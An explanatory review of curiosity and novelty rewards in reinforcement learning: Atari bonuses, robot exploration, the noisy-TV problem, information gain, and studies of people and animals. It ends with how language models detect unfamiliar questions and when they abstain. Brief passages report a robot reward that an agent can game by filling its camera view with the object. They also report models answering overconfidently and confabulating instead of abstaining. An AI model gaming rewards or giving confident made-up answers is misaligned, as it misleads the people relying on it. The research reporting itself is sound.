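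Scores then rose quickly. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) lists about 14,000 points for agents that completed the first level, one of which used RND, and 400,000 for Go-Explore. But the RND agent also used 1.97 billion frames of experience, almost 20 times as many as the pseudo-count agent. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is just over a year of continuous play, compared with 19 days for the pseudo-count agent.

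The papers also differed in their learning algorithms and network designs. Some researchers ended the episode whenever the player lost a life, and some added random noise to the controls to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. The pseudo-count agent used a modified training target, which improved its results even without the bonus. Nearly all the researchers tuned their settings on Montezuma's Revenge itself. A higher score could have come from any of these differences or from a better novelty reward.

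### Whether the bonuses help in other games

To separate these causes, Ali Taïga and colleagues gave different bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and kept its learning settings fixed. Rainbow combines several improvements to an earlier Atari agent. The bonuses were ICM, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count, one from a simple density model called CTS and one from a neural network called PixelCNN. The comparison agent used ε-greedy exploration and no bonus. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, with noise in the controls, and the main training curves averaged five runs.

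| Games | Results with bonuses, compared with ε-greedy |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Much better with RND and both pseudo-counts, slightly better with ICM |
| Six other games considered hard to explore | About the same, but clearly worse on Gravitar |
| The original Atari training set, mostly easy games | About the same with RND and ICM; worse with CTS pseudo-counts on every game but Seaquest |
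| All 60 games | Better on a few and worse on others, by roughly equal amounts |

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, so RND had no advantage over the older bonuses. Every bonus also did better than in its original paper at the same number of frames. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, attributes this mostly to the stronger agent, Rainbow. The stronger agent also explains why ε-greedy could keep up on the other "hard" games. Researchers had classified them as hard because an older agent failed on them using random exploration, but Rainbow did not.

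A bonus can lower the score in an easy game because it changes what the agent is rewarded for. If random play already finds plenty of points, seeking new images takes time away from scoring. Ali Taïga and colleagues did not find a pattern of losses on easy games offset by gains on hard ones. The only method that improved results fairly consistently across the 60 games was NoisyNets, though it did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge. NoisyNets adds adjustable random noise to the network's weights and gives no novelty reward.

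Two further experiments tested whether tuning or training length explained the bonuses' poor results. Tuning RND and the CTS pseudo-count on five other games improved their results on those games, but not on easy games outside that set. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million didn't help any of the methods on the hard games.

These results show that success on Montezuma's Revenge is a poor guide to success elsewhere, but not that novelty rewards are useless. On that game, random exploration failed and the same agent with a bonus succeeded, which is good evidence that the bonus caused the difference. The study was limited, however, because Ali Taïga and colleagues tested the RND formula without other techniques from the original paper that had been critical to its final score. They also measured points rather than how much of each game the agents explored, and an agent could explore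 more without scoring more.

### Novelty that concerns the task

A similar problem has since appeared in robot experiments. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms on five tasks, such as opening a microwave or lifting a block, and rewarded them only for success. One of the comparison methods, a recent variant of RND, often made learning worse. Maps of the hand's positions show that the arm trained with this variant spread its movements fairly evenly over the space it could reach. Most of that space had nothing to do with the task, which may explain the worse learning.

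Concept-driven exploration (CDE) restricts the novelty reward to objects relevant to the task. A language model reads the task description and names the object to handle, such as "microwave door handle". A vision-language model then marks the object's pixels in images from a camera on the robot's wrist. The robot's network learns to reproduce these marks, and its error is the intrinsic reward. The error should be large when the object is in view from an unfamiliar position and small once that view is familiar. The robot needs the vision-language model only during training.

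Removing the intrinsic reward, while keeping the rest of the method, halved the average success rate.

| Task | With the intrinsic reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 90% | 20% |
| Knob | 77% | 31% |
| Switch | 90% | 40% |
| Cabinet | 90% | 99% |
| Lift | 95% | 31% |
| Average | 88% | 44% |

Standard errors for single tasks were as high as 24 points, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one task. The exception was opening the cabinet, which the agent learned slightly better without a bonus. This fits the Atari results, because the task takes few interactions with the object.

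Mao and colleagues also tried replacing this reward with a simpler one, proportional to the number of marked pixels. It did about as well on the four kitchen tasks but reached only 48% on lifting. An agent can collect the simpler reward by making the object fill the camera's view, without picking it up. A novelty reward is harder to exploit this way because the same view soon stops producing a reward.

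The evidence is weaker that CDE works by directing the robot to the right object. In the knob task, the vision-language model's marks overlapped the true object by less than 1%, yet CDE still did better than the comparison methods. Its advantage may therefore come partly from something other than accurate knowledge of the object, such as the extra practice in processing images. Mao and colleagues also transferred the lifting policy to a real arm without further training, and it succeeded in eight of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and they reported no results for other methods on the real arm.

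*Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (Yamani, Williams and MacDonald, 2026) also uses novelty to select which past experiences an agent learns from. Most agents store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. This agent more often chooses those with a high sum of novelty and surprise scores. Novelty is how badly a network reconstructs the current image, and surprise is the error in predicting the next features. For example, a familiar door that suddenly sticks is surprising but not novel. In one version, the same sum is also an intrinsic reward. The paper reports faster learning than existing methods on five simulated control tasks. However, some of these tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run fast, reward progress at every step, so they are weak tests of whether an agent can find rare rewards.

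### Behaviour without any task

Because scores on a task can't show what an intrinsic reward does by itself, Kutscher and colleagues trained agents with no task reward, using 20 intrinsic rewards in the same simulated fruit fly body. Every tenth of a second, the agent picked one of seven movements, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. All 20 methods used the same network design, surroundings and amount of training.

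The methods included ICM, RND, Never Give Up, several entropy rewards and C-TeC, a recent method based on temporal contrastive learning. C-TeC trains a network to match each situation with what happened soon afterwards, and rewards the agent for reaching outcomes that the network matches poorly. It resembles ICM but uses outcomes beyond the next step.

After training, Kutscher and colleagues placed each simulated fly on a rolling ball and compared it with recordings from real flies in the same situation. In the real flies, activity in one brain region weakly predicted the direction of the next turn about 8 to 15 seconds in advance. DIAYN, which has no novelty score, produced the closest overall match. It gives the agent a label and rewards the agent when another network can identify the label from what the agent observes, so agents with different labels learn to behave differently. Some of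 the other methods produced flies that never turned, or turned only one way, in at least one test run.

The paper carefully compares the behaviour that different rewards produce in one body, but it judges them by how closely that behaviour resembles a fly's. A reward could produce behaviour very unlike a fly's and still be the best way to find new things. The results do show that rewards other than novelty and prediction error can make an agent explore, and that some intrinsic rewards can leave it repeating a few movements.

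### Curious robots that learn commands

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) tested whether curiosity helps robots follow instructions they haven't practised. *Science Advances* published it in July 2026. The simulated robot resembles a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm, 16 touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. It receives commands such as "push left blue pole". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands, and the robots practised 60 of them. The test used the other 120, which combined familiar words in new ways.

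The robot's network predicts its next observations and keeps a belief about its current situation, in the form of a probability distribution. The total reward at each step is

r + η · KL(q ‖ p) + α · H.

Here r is the reward for carrying out the command, and H measures how random the robot's movements are. The middle term is the curiosity reward, which measures how much the latest observation changed the belief from p to q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, it is half the squared distance between their centres. An observation that moves the centre from 0 to 2 gives a divergence of 2, and one that moves it from 0 to 0.2 gives 0.02. The constants η and α set the weights.

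This is information about the robot's current situation, not directly about how the world works. The team built on an earlier method that did measure information about how the world works, by comparing beliefs about the network's own parameters. In the newer version, the robot's policy learns to seek observations that change its beliefs, while the predicting network learns to reduce those changes. The reward fades as the predictions improve.

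After 60,000 training episodes of up to 30 steps each, robots without the curiosity reward succeeded on 41% of the unpractised commands, compared with 85.1% for robots with the full reward. These are averages over ten robots in each group, and Herald Business reported the difference as a doubling of the success rate. But the robots without curiosity were still improving at that point, and they reached 80.8% when Tinker and colleagues trained them for 120,000 episodes. The main benefit of curiosity was therefore faster learning, since the curious robots needed about half as much experience to reach a similar level. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity isn't strictly necessary for this kind of generalisation.

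What the robots were curious about also mattered. A second voice told the robot whenever it achieved any possible goal, even one nobody had asked for. The 85.1% comes from robots that also earned curiosity rewards for what this voice said. Robots that were curious only about vision, touch and arm position did less well. One plausible reason is that an unexpected announcement comes only when the robot has just completed a goal, so curiosity about the voice draws it toward useful actions. As with CDE, the novelty reward was closely connected to the task.

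Curiosity was also not enough when the robots had little variety to learn from. With four verbs, four colours and three shapes, curious robots practised 16 of the 48 commands and succeeded on only 29% of the others. Robots with a more varied vocabulary practised 60 commands, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of practising more commands.

Midway through training, the curious robots often did things unrelated to their commands. *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, an article from the researchers' institute, OIST, describes the robots knocking over objects, which no task required, and quotes Tinker as saying that this play-like behaviour helped them learn faster. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that robots with the curiosity reward learned faster. To test whether play helped, the researchers would need curious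 robots that couldn't knock things over.

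## Experiments that separate learnable novelty from noise

An agent rewarded for prediction error has no reason to leave a screen of random images, because its error never falls. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) traces it to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Burda and colleagues demonstrated it in 2018 by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Agents rewarded for prediction error learned to reach the end of the maze much more slowly with the television there. The same kind of reward had worked surprisingly well in environments without such chance events.

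### A coin and a pattern

Suppose an agent can watch two lights. A fair coin decides whether the first is on or off at each step, and the second alternates. On counts as 1 and off as 0. The agent starts by predicting 0.5 for both lights, so its squared error is 0.25 for each. No better prediction exists for the first light, so that error stays at 0.25. For the alternating light, suppose each observation halves the gap between the agent's prediction and the light's next state. In the table, learning progress is the amount by which the error falls before the next observation.

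| Observation | Error, coin | Error, pattern | Progress, coin | Progress, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Total of the first 100 | 25 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error receives 75 times as much reward from the coin as from the pattern. If the agent is rewarded for learning progress instead, it receives nothing from the coin and at most 0.25 from the pattern, which is the amount of error that learning can remove.

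A coin can still provide some learning progress. If the agent starts by believing that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, its average error falls from 0.41 to 0.25 as it learns that the coin is fair, and it receives the difference, 0.16, as reward. Random network distillation, by contrast, copes with the coin because the light has only two states and both soon become familiar. It would keep producing reward for a screen that kept showing new images.

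### Estimating learning progress

Schmidhuber proposed learning progress as a reward in 1991, and Oudeyer and Kaplan developed it further in the 2000s. In the form that Elmoznino and colleagues give, the reward for reaching state s is

log p(s | new model) − log p(s | old model),

where the new model has trained on the observation of s and the old one has not. Suppose a model estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). After ten tosses with five heads, the estimate is 0.5. Another head raises it to 7/13, and the reward is log(0.538/0.5) ≈ 0.074. A tail would have earned the same. After a thousand evenly split tosses, the reward for the next toss is only 0.001, whereas a reward of −log p(s), called surprisal, would still be 0.69.

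Computing this reward means updating the model after every observation, which is slow for a large network. A faster method compares the average error in one period with the average in the next, but random variation can look like progress. If the agent's estimate for the coin is 0.6 instead of 0.5, its squared error is 0.16 after heads and 0.36 after tails. The difference between two ten-toss averages has a standard deviation of about 0.045, nearly as large as the real progress on the pattern's second observation. An agent that is rewarded when its error falls but not penalised when it rises will therefore earn reward from noise. Longer averages reduce this problem but delay the reward for real progress.

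Learning progress also doesn't help with tasks that take many attempts before the error starts to fall. Until then, a difficult lock produces the same reward as static, and the agent may leave just before it would have started to learn.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another remedy is to train several models on the same data from different random starting weights, and reward the agent for reaching situations where their predictions differ. If two models put the chance that a light is on at 0.2 and 0.8, the variance of their predictions is 0.09. After enough tosses of a fair coin, both models predict 0.5 for heads, so the variance falls to 0 even though the squared prediction error remains 0.25. The agent can also calculate this variance before it acts, because the calculation doesn't require the outcome.

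The models must, however, disagree where data are lacking. Networks of the same design can generalise in the same wrong way, and an unfamiliar place then earns no reward. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the ensemble predicted future returns instead of the next observation and its members learned from shared targets. The variance between them fell to about 10⁻⁷, too little to guide exploration, so the agent's reward relied on visit counts instead.

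### Information gain and Bayesian surprise

Information gain measures directly what disagreement approximates. Let θ stand for the unknown rules of the environment and s for the next observation. Then

information gain = H(s) − E[H(s | θ)],

where H(s) is the agent's total uncertainty about the observation and the second term is the aleatoric part. BALD uses the same quantity to choose examples for labelling.

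Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The agent puts the chance of heads at 75%, so H(s) is 0.81 bits. If the type of coin were known, the average uncertainty would be 0.5 bits, because a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has none. The information gain from a toss is therefore 0.31 bits. If the coin lands tails, it must be fair. The uncertainty about the next toss is then 1 bit, the highest possible, but the information gain is 0.

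Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changed the agent's beliefs, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated beliefs from the prior ones. For the doubtful coin, tails produces a surprise of 1 bit and heads 0.08 bits. Weighted by their probabilities of 25% and 75%, these average 0.31 bits. This average, the expected Bayesian surprise, is the information gain. AutoDiscovery, a language-model system that chooses which hypotheses to test, also uses Bayesian surprise.

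Elmoznino and colleagues treat information gain as the ideal reward for curiosity and explain why agents seldom use it exactly. Designers must list the possible environments in advance, and updating beliefs over all of them usually takes too much computation. If the list omits the true environment, the agent can also settle on a wrong answer. For example, an agent that considered only fair and two-headed coins would become certain that a coin biased toward tails was fair, and would stop investigating it.

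Furutanpey and Dustdar add a penalty for noise, so the agent maximizes information gain − λ · E[H(s | θ)]. With λ = 0.5, the doubtful coin scores 0.06 bits and a known fair coin scores −0.5, so an agent with nothing left to learn moves away from noise. With λ = 1, the doubtful coin scores −0.19 bits, and the agent avoids a coin it could have learned from. Their method therefore withholds the penalty where the agent could soon reach something unfamiliar. An agent rewarded only for avoiding surprise can settle in a dark room where nothing happens. Furutanpey and Dustdar tested their combination on two 10-by-10 grid worlds and left detailed comparisons to later work, so its advantages are mostly theoretical so far.

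### Curiosity with a frozen model

To avoid retraining a model after every observation, Elmoznino and colleagues used a sequence model that learns in context. Such a model's weights are frozen after training on many environments, but it can still adapt to a new one because its predictions depend on the observations in its input. For example, a model trained on tosses of many different coins predicts a new coin's next toss better when its input includes twenty earlier tosses of that coin.

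The agent's reward for an observation is the amount by which it improves the frozen model's later predictions. To calculate it, the method hides that observation from the model's input and measures how much less probable the later observations become. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the average reward equals

information gain + carry-over − residual.

The residual is information about the rules that later observations do not reflect, and it disappears in long episodes. Carry-over is how much an observation helps predict the next one merely because it shows the current state. It remains even after the agent knows all the rules.

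Suppose a screen shows one of two pictures and switches at random in 10% of steps, and the agent knows this. Seeing the current picture reduces the agent's uncertainty about the next one from 0.68 bits to 0.47, so the agent earns about 0.21 bits at every step, although it has nothing left to learn. If the screen instead chose each picture by coin toss, the agent would earn nothing. This reward therefore solves the usual noisy-TV problem but leaves the agent vulnerable to a screen that changes slowly.

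Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that for any reward computed from finitely many of the frozen model's predictions, there is an environment in which the reward differs on average from information gain, so no formula can remove the error in every environment. The proof concerns environments that involve chance and in which each state influences the next, which includes most places a robot might explore.

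The result is better when an observation depends on the chosen action and the hidden rules but not on the current state, because the reward then approaches information gain as the number of observations grows. This is the case when choosing which example to label, or when running a series of laboratory tests in which no test affects the next. Elmoznino and colleagues report that policies trained with this reward explored optimally in controlled experiments.

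In both cases, the theory assumes that the new environment comes from the family the model was trained on, and that the model makes ideal predictions for that family. The method can therefore direct an agent toward unknown details of a familiar kind of environment. In a new kind of environment, the model's predictions may be wrong in ways that make the reward meaningless.

### Surprise when the environment changes

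Bayesian surprise also weakens as data accumulate. Suppose an agent estimates an average, and a new measurement lies 10 units from its estimate. The estimate moves by 2 units if this is the fifth measurement, but by only 0.001 if it is the ten-thousandth. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, call this stubbornness and give the J particle as an example. It lived unusually long for its class, but one particle would hardly have changed a physicist's estimate of the average lifetime. However, this criticism depends on the model, because the particle could have greatly changed the beliefs of a physicist who had also considered that a new class of particle might exist.

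In a paper published in the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science* in August 2026, Wang and colleagues propose mutual information surprise, a measure that covers a batch of observations. It is the change in the estimated mutual information between a system's input x and output y after m new observations are added to n old ones. Mutual information, I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x), is the amount by which knowing x reduces uncertainty about y.

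The system reacts only if the change falls outside the range

log((n + m)/n) ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) · log(n + m)/(n + m),

where ρ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. With 100 old observations, 10 new ones and ρ = 0.05, the range runs from about −0.27 to 0.46. The response then depends on which part of the mutual information changed most.

| Change | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Falls because inputs became less varied | The system keeps sampling the same region | Explore more |
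| Falls because outputs became less predictable | More noise, or a change in the process | Split the data into old and new and continue with both until one fails |
| Rises because inputs became more varied | Very aggressive exploration | Explore less |
| Rises because outputs became more varied | A discovery | Carry on |

Noise present from the start doesn't trigger an alarm, because it doesn't change the mutual information. Wang and colleagues report that a system using these responses was more stable and accurate than systems using the older measures, both in artificial tests and in a simulation that mapped changing pollution.

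Mutual information limits how well any model could predict the outputs, so a rise shows that there is more to learn, not that the system has learned it. The estimate is also unreliable when values rarely repeat. If every input and every output in a sample is different, the standard estimate equals log n, whether the outputs follow a perfect pattern or are pure noise. Wang and colleagues avoid this by sorting values into ten bins, but their range assumes far fewer observations than possible values, and 100 observations in ten bins violate that assumption. Repeated values would be rarer with camera images, because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

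### People and agents in the same game

Researchers have also tested whether these measures describe how people explore when they aren't told what to look for. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) had adults, children aged 8 to 12 and artificial agents play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some steps require others, such as making a wooden pickaxe before mining coal. People had up to 20 minutes to play, with no stated goal or visible score. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the analysis covered 24 adults and 26 children.

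The team measured how many of the game's milestones each player reached, then calculated three further quantities from the record of play.

- Entropy is calculated from the share of time a player spends in each state, as in entropy rewards.
- Information gain is the average increase in log(1 + N) per action, where N is how often the player has tried that action in that state. The first try adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10.
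- Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a player's action and the next state. Four actions with four different, reliable results give 2 bits. Four buttons that all bring up a random television picture give 0.

This version of information gain is only a count, so pressing a useless button for the first time adds as much as making a first pickaxe, and a coin toss counts like any other action. The study therefore doesn't test whether people prefer learnable novelty to noise. Empowerment comes closer to separating the two, because random results do not increase it.

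Adults reached more milestones than children and outscored the agents with intrinsic rewards on every exploration measure. Agents trained with NovelD, which rewards moving from familiar to unfamiliar states, did about as well as children but covered less of the map. Agents trained with APT, which rewards entropy, did worse, scoring below the other trained agents even on entropy. APT measures variety in a network's features, which may not match the states the researchers counted, so this result doesn't show that variety is a poor goal. Each agent had a million steps, while adults averaged about 2,700 actions, but people had a lifetime of experience. The preprint reports that 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played Minecraft.

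Among both adults and children, players who made more progress had higher entropy and empowerment. Information gain was higher with more progress only among adults. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children may try many actions that have no effect. The preprint found no such correlation among adults either, so the adult result may depend on details of the analysis.

These correlations are weak evidence about what motivates people. The researchers count what the player is carrying as part of the state, so anyone who makes a pickaxe automatically reaches new states and gains new options. Progress in the game would then raise entropy and empowerment even if the player wanted neither. Total empowerment is also summed over states, so people who play longer tend to score higher. Lidayan and colleagues write that empowerment appeared to drive human performance, but they did not train an agent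 to seek it. Training one would show whether seeking empowerment is enough to produce good exploration. Testing whether people seek it would require a game in which the most empowering action differs from the most novel one.

The study also recorded what players said to themselves. Children who stated goals more often, such as needing meat, reached more milestones, with a correlation of 0.8. But there were only ten children, and the correlation has two possible explanations. Stating goals might help children play well, or children who already know what to do might find it easier to state their goals.

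### Infants, flies and pigeons

Infants provide a more direct test of learning progress. For *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026), Poli and colleagues studied 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. Infobae, a news site, reports that the infants watched coloured shapes whose positions followed learnable patterns, while a device tracked their eyes. They tended to look away when their rate of learning fell below their own average. An agent following this rule would leave both the coin and a pattern it had mastered. But the researchers had to infer learning from the infants' behaviour, and a tired infant could both learn more slowly and look away.

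Poli and colleagues then built the rule into artificial networks so they could vary curiosity alone. Curious networks switched to another of 20 tasks when their learning slowed below a threshold, while less curious ones switched at random. Both groups mastered the training tasks, but the curious networks did better on new ones. When connections between distant units were also penalized, the curious networks developed densely connected groups of units, somewhat like regions of a brain. These results support the claim that choosing tasks by learning progress can improve later learning in such networks, but they don't show that infants' brains develop for the same reason. Alireza Modirshanechi, a researcher who was not involved, told reporters that the less curious networks might catch up with much longer training. Poli considers this unlikely because both groups did equally well on the training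 tasks. In the experiment with robots that learned commands, however, those without curiosity nearly caught up after twice as many episodes.

A similarity between how the robots and children learn is even weaker evidence. In a further experiment with those robots, some commands required the opposite of what the words meant. Herald Business reports that the success rate of nine out of ten robots fell and then recovered, much as children who say an irregular word correctly may later get it wrong for a while. Any system that learns a general rule before its exceptions could show the same dip and recovery, with or without curiosity.

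In the fruit-fly study, Kutscher and colleagues found that some intrinsic rewards reproduced the flies' average tendency to turn left or right but not the brain activity that preceded a turn, so a match in behaviour can mislead. Overall, DIAYN matched the flies better than learning progress, ensemble disagreement and several forms of empowerment did. However, the real flies walked on a ball in darkness with their heads fixed, so they had almost nothing new to find. The comparison is informative about spontaneous movement but provides little evidence about how a fly responds to novelty.

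Animals don't always seek information in the way these rewards imply. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes a 1974 experiment in which pigeons chose between an option that always gave food and one that gave food half the time. They preferred the uncertain option if a coloured light told them in advance whether food was coming, even though they got half as much food and could do nothing with the information. When the lights were uninformative, they strongly preferred the option that always gave food. People sometimes avoid information they could use. Many of those at risk of Huntington's disease underestimate their risk and decline genetic testing.

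Gershman proposes that animals seek outcomes that are better than they expected. If so, they should want information when their expectations are too low and avoid it when their expectations are too high. A pure information-gain reward would favour information in both cases. The evidence that pigeons' expectations are too low is indirect. They choose the uncertain option mainly when the delay between the light and the food is long, and a long delay should make their estimates less accurate and pull them toward a low starting expectation.

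## Tests of whether language models recognise what they do not know

Outsiders seldom know what data a large language model was trained on, so they can't easily choose test inputs that fall outside it. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, add that the training data are so broad that text unlike them is hard to find. They also point out that a model is trained in several phases on different material. It isn't clear which phase should define what is familiar.

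"Unfamiliar" can also mean three things here. The text may be unusual, as when a program trained to summarise news articles receives a recipe. The text may be ordinary but ask for a fact the model never learned, such as the birthday of a little-known researcher. Or the question may have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give, and mentions the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

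Only unusual text is out-of-distribution in the sense used for images. A question about an obscure birthday looks like thousands of others, so a detector of unusual text will not flag it. More training data could supply the birthday but not the weight of the dog. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that much research on abstention (withholding a definite answer) concentrates on questions that no model should answer. Whether a model should abstain from an answerable question depends on how likely that model is to be wrong.

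### Token probabilities and hidden states

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a simple novelty score is the average of −log p over the tokens of its output, or log-perplexity. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the score is (0.11 + 0.69)/2 = 0.40. Like softmax probability for images, this score measures doubt about the output, which is different from unfamiliarity of the input. A familiar article can get a high score because it has many good summaries, so the probability of any one wording is low. The score can also be low for an unfamiliar article if the model responds with a stock phrase to which it assigns high probability. Hofmann and colleagues cite a summariser trained on BBC articles that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

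Other detectors use hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. An earlier method averaged these over the whole text and measured the average's Mahalanobis distance from the training data. Averaging can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. For example, if every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1), both average to (0, 0).

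AP-OOD avoids this by learning a set of query vectors from familiar text. For each query w, it does the following.

1. Take the dot product of w with each token's hidden state, multiply by a constant β, and turn the results into weights with softmax.
2. Compute the weighted average of the hidden states, and take its dot product with w.
3. Do the same for all the tokens of the training texts together, and square the difference between the two results.

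The novelty score is the sum of these squares over all queries. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text's tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.98 and 0.02. Step 2 therefore gives 1.93, the same value as for the training texts, so the score is 0. In the unfamiliar text both dot products are 0, so step 2 gives 0 and the score is (0 − 1.93)² ≈ 3.7.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD with four unfamiliar datasets on a summariser trained on BBC articles, and with eight on an English-to-French translator. The table shows averages over those datasets. Perplexity uses the output, and the other scores use hidden states from the input or output, as marked.

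| Score | Summarisation: AUROC | Summarisation: FPR95 | Translation: AUROC | Translation: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 63% | 0.72 | 77% |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.88 | 40% | 0.71 | 80% |
| AP-OOD, input | 0.99 | 5% | 0.75 | 75% |
| AP-OOD, output | 0.96 | 16% | 0.77 | 70% |

The gain on summarisation was largest for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the hardest set. AP-OOD accepted 13% of unfamiliar articles as familiar, compared with 74% for the best earlier method, while perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. On translation, even AP-OOD accepted most unfamiliar sentences. Perplexity was more competitive on this task, which Hofmann and colleagues attribute to the small number of acceptable translations of a sentence. With fewer acceptable wordings, a low probability is a better sign that the input is unfamiliar.

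These models are small and their training data are public. The team also tried a general language model with 160 million parameters, but left tests on models as large as those now in common use for later work.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

A model's answers are more likely than the question to show that it never learned a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term confabulation for such answers, which a model produces without supporting knowledge and which change arbitrarily between attempts.

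Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures this variation. Researchers put the same question to the model several times, group the answers that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups' shares. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the result is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten agree, the result is 0, even if the model words its answer in ten different ways. Without the grouping, those ten wordings would give ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and look like great uncertainty.

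Semantic entropy is also 0 when a model repeats the same error, so a question looks perfectly familiar if the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten. In a real case close to this, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. With only two groups of answers, the entropy can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is lower than in the example above, where six of the ten answers might be right. The score can also be too high, for example when a model that knows every French city is asked to name any one and gives many different answers.

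### Confidence in words and in choices

Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Training can undo this calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities for options A to D closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which the confidence that models expressed in words had limited accuracy and transferred poorly to new kinds of question.

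A model's choice to answer or abstain can reveal how confident it is, even if it doesn't state its confidence. In the *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told models how much credit they would get for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer and an error earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

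All four models abstained more often when abstaining earned more credit. But when abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, every model scored lower than it would have by never answering. At the 75% level, this means that fewer than three quarters of each model's answers were correct. The models used default settings, so the results are better evidence of general overconfidence than of how the four compare.

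### Internal features for known and unknown names

Some researchers have looked for a signal of unfamiliarity inside the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features that respond to names the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to athletes or films it can't recall facts about.

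Ferrando and colleagues found these features in a base model, which had only learned to continue text. When they manipulated the features in the chat version, they changed whether it refused to answer. They suggest that chat training had repurposed an existing mechanism. The features also disrupted the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the place where the model writes its answer.

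Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced a similar mechanism in 2025. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026), a circuit for declining to answer was active by default, and a familiar name switched it off. The mechanism failed when the name was familiar but the fact was not. For example, a model may have learned a researcher's name from dozens of papers that never mentioned their birthday or dissertation title. Recognising the name then suppresses the refusal, and the model makes up an answer. Both findings come from detailed study of particular models and don't show how often the mechanism fails in ordinary use.

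### How often models abstain

A model can have an internal signal that a question is unfamiliar and still answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out necessary details, have an unclear purpose or concern events after the model's training. A second language model judged whether each response abstained, and was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

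The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025. Their recall, the share of these questions on which they abstained, ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical dataset. Increasing the size of Meta's Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

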